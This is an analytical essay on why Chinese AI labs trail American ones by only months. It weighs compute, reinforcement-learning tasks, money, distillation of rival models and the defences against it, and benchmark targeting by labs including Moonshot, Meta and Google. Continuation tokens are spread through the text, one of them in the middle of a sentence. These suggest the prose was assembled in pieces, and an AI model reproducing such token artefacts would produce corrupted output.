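The follower gains a lot from more chips whether or not tasks are scarce, so its demand for chips is weak evidence either way. The leader's demand is better evidence. A leader with few tasks would gain only 5% by doubling its compute, and would do better to spend the money on tasks. Anthropic is instead quadrupling its spending on compute each year, which suggests it has enough tasks to keep many more processors useful.

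Besides reinforcement learning, both leading and trailing labs need chips to serve customers, pretrain larger models and run experiments, none of which necessarily requires more reinforcement-learning tasks. Moonshot, one of the trailing labs, had to stop accepting new subscriptions after releasing K3, so some of its demand for chips must come from customers. Finding out whether compute limits a lab's reinforcement learning would require knowing how the lab divides its chips among these uses.

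In the long run, money may limit labs that trail in compute more than export controls do. Epoch AI finds that China's six leading AI firms together earn about 10% as much from AI as OpenAI and Anthropic do. 刘 cites Meta executives who say that running a one-gigawatt data centre for a year costs around $15 billion. Even if Chinese labs could buy any chip they liked, few could pay for many such centres.

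SemiAnalysis thinks Chinese labs have too little compute to reach the frontier. Epoch AI regards compute as the biggest factor in who can compete at the frontier, and in April 2026 it thought the gap between American and Chinese models was unlikely to narrow much within two or three years. Tang Jie of Zhipu AI has said the gap may be widening. Since then, K3 and K3.1 Pro have done better than these views suggest, though both remain behind the best closed models overall.

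### Could distillation explain the short lags?

Epoch AI guesses that distillation reduces the compute a follower needs several-fold. If it makes a follower's compute go four times as far, a tenfold compute ratio is effectively 2.5, which is a lead of about four months at Greenblatt's exchange rate. This matches the lag Epoch AI measured in May 2026, even though the calculation doesn't include a shortage of environments.

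Events in the second half of 2026 were a rough test. According to 佘, Anthropic strengthened its defences against distillation after K3 came out, and three American security agencies publicly accused Chinese companies of distilling. For over two months Chinese labs released only smaller, cheaper models, while OpenAI, Anthropic and Google released one flagship after another. Many people concluded that Chinese progress had depended on distillation, but Moonshot then released K3.1 Pro, which ranked fourth in the world on Artificial Analysis's index.

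佘 sees this as the clearest counterexample to the claim that Chinese models owe everything to distillation. Raschka's figures partly support this view, because K3 was 95 days behind at release and K3.1 Pro was only 64. But Moonshot could have trained K3.1 Pro on outputs that it or others had collected before the defences improved, and the defences may not have blocked all collection since then. K3.1 Pro also builds on K3, so it would inherit whatever K3 had gained from distillation. Two months without a major release aren't strong evidence for the opposite view, because Moonshot normally takes about six months between major models.

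Distillation also helps a follower get more from its environments. A model that has learned from a stronger one succeeds more often on hard tasks, so more of the follower's tasks give a useful training signal. If a ban on distillation lengthened the lag, part of the reason might be that the follower's existing tasks were too hard for models trained without it.

### Could benchmark targeting explain them?

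Trailing labs that train on tasks resembling a benchmark can look closer to the frontier than they are. Epoch AI warns that distilled models may be especially prone to this. The longer lags in cybersecurity and furniture assembly would make sense if labs target these tests less than the general ones. But the furniture test is small, with 60 photographs from three pieces of furniture.

Companies with plenty of compute face the same suspicion. SemiAnalysis accuses Google of tuning Gemini 3.5 Flash to benchmarks and says the model does far worse in real use than its rivals. 刘 reports similar complaints about Meta's Muse Wonder. One engineer spent $200 testing it on a game and a programming tool and found it clearly worse than the leading labs' models. Another user paid $14.30 for a rocket scene that looked worse than one Kimi had made for $6.95. These are single cases, and 刘 mentions that a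 technical fault might be responsible. But if the complaints are typical, Meta was further behind in October than its third place suggested, and Moonshot's one-point deficit to Meta is weaker evidence about the effect of compute.

Targeting can't easily explain K3's success in the front-end coding ranking, because developers voted blind and there was no fixed set of answers to train on. Moonshot could still have trained K3 to produce the kind of page that voters like, and a page that wins a quick comparison isn't always the one a company would want to maintain.
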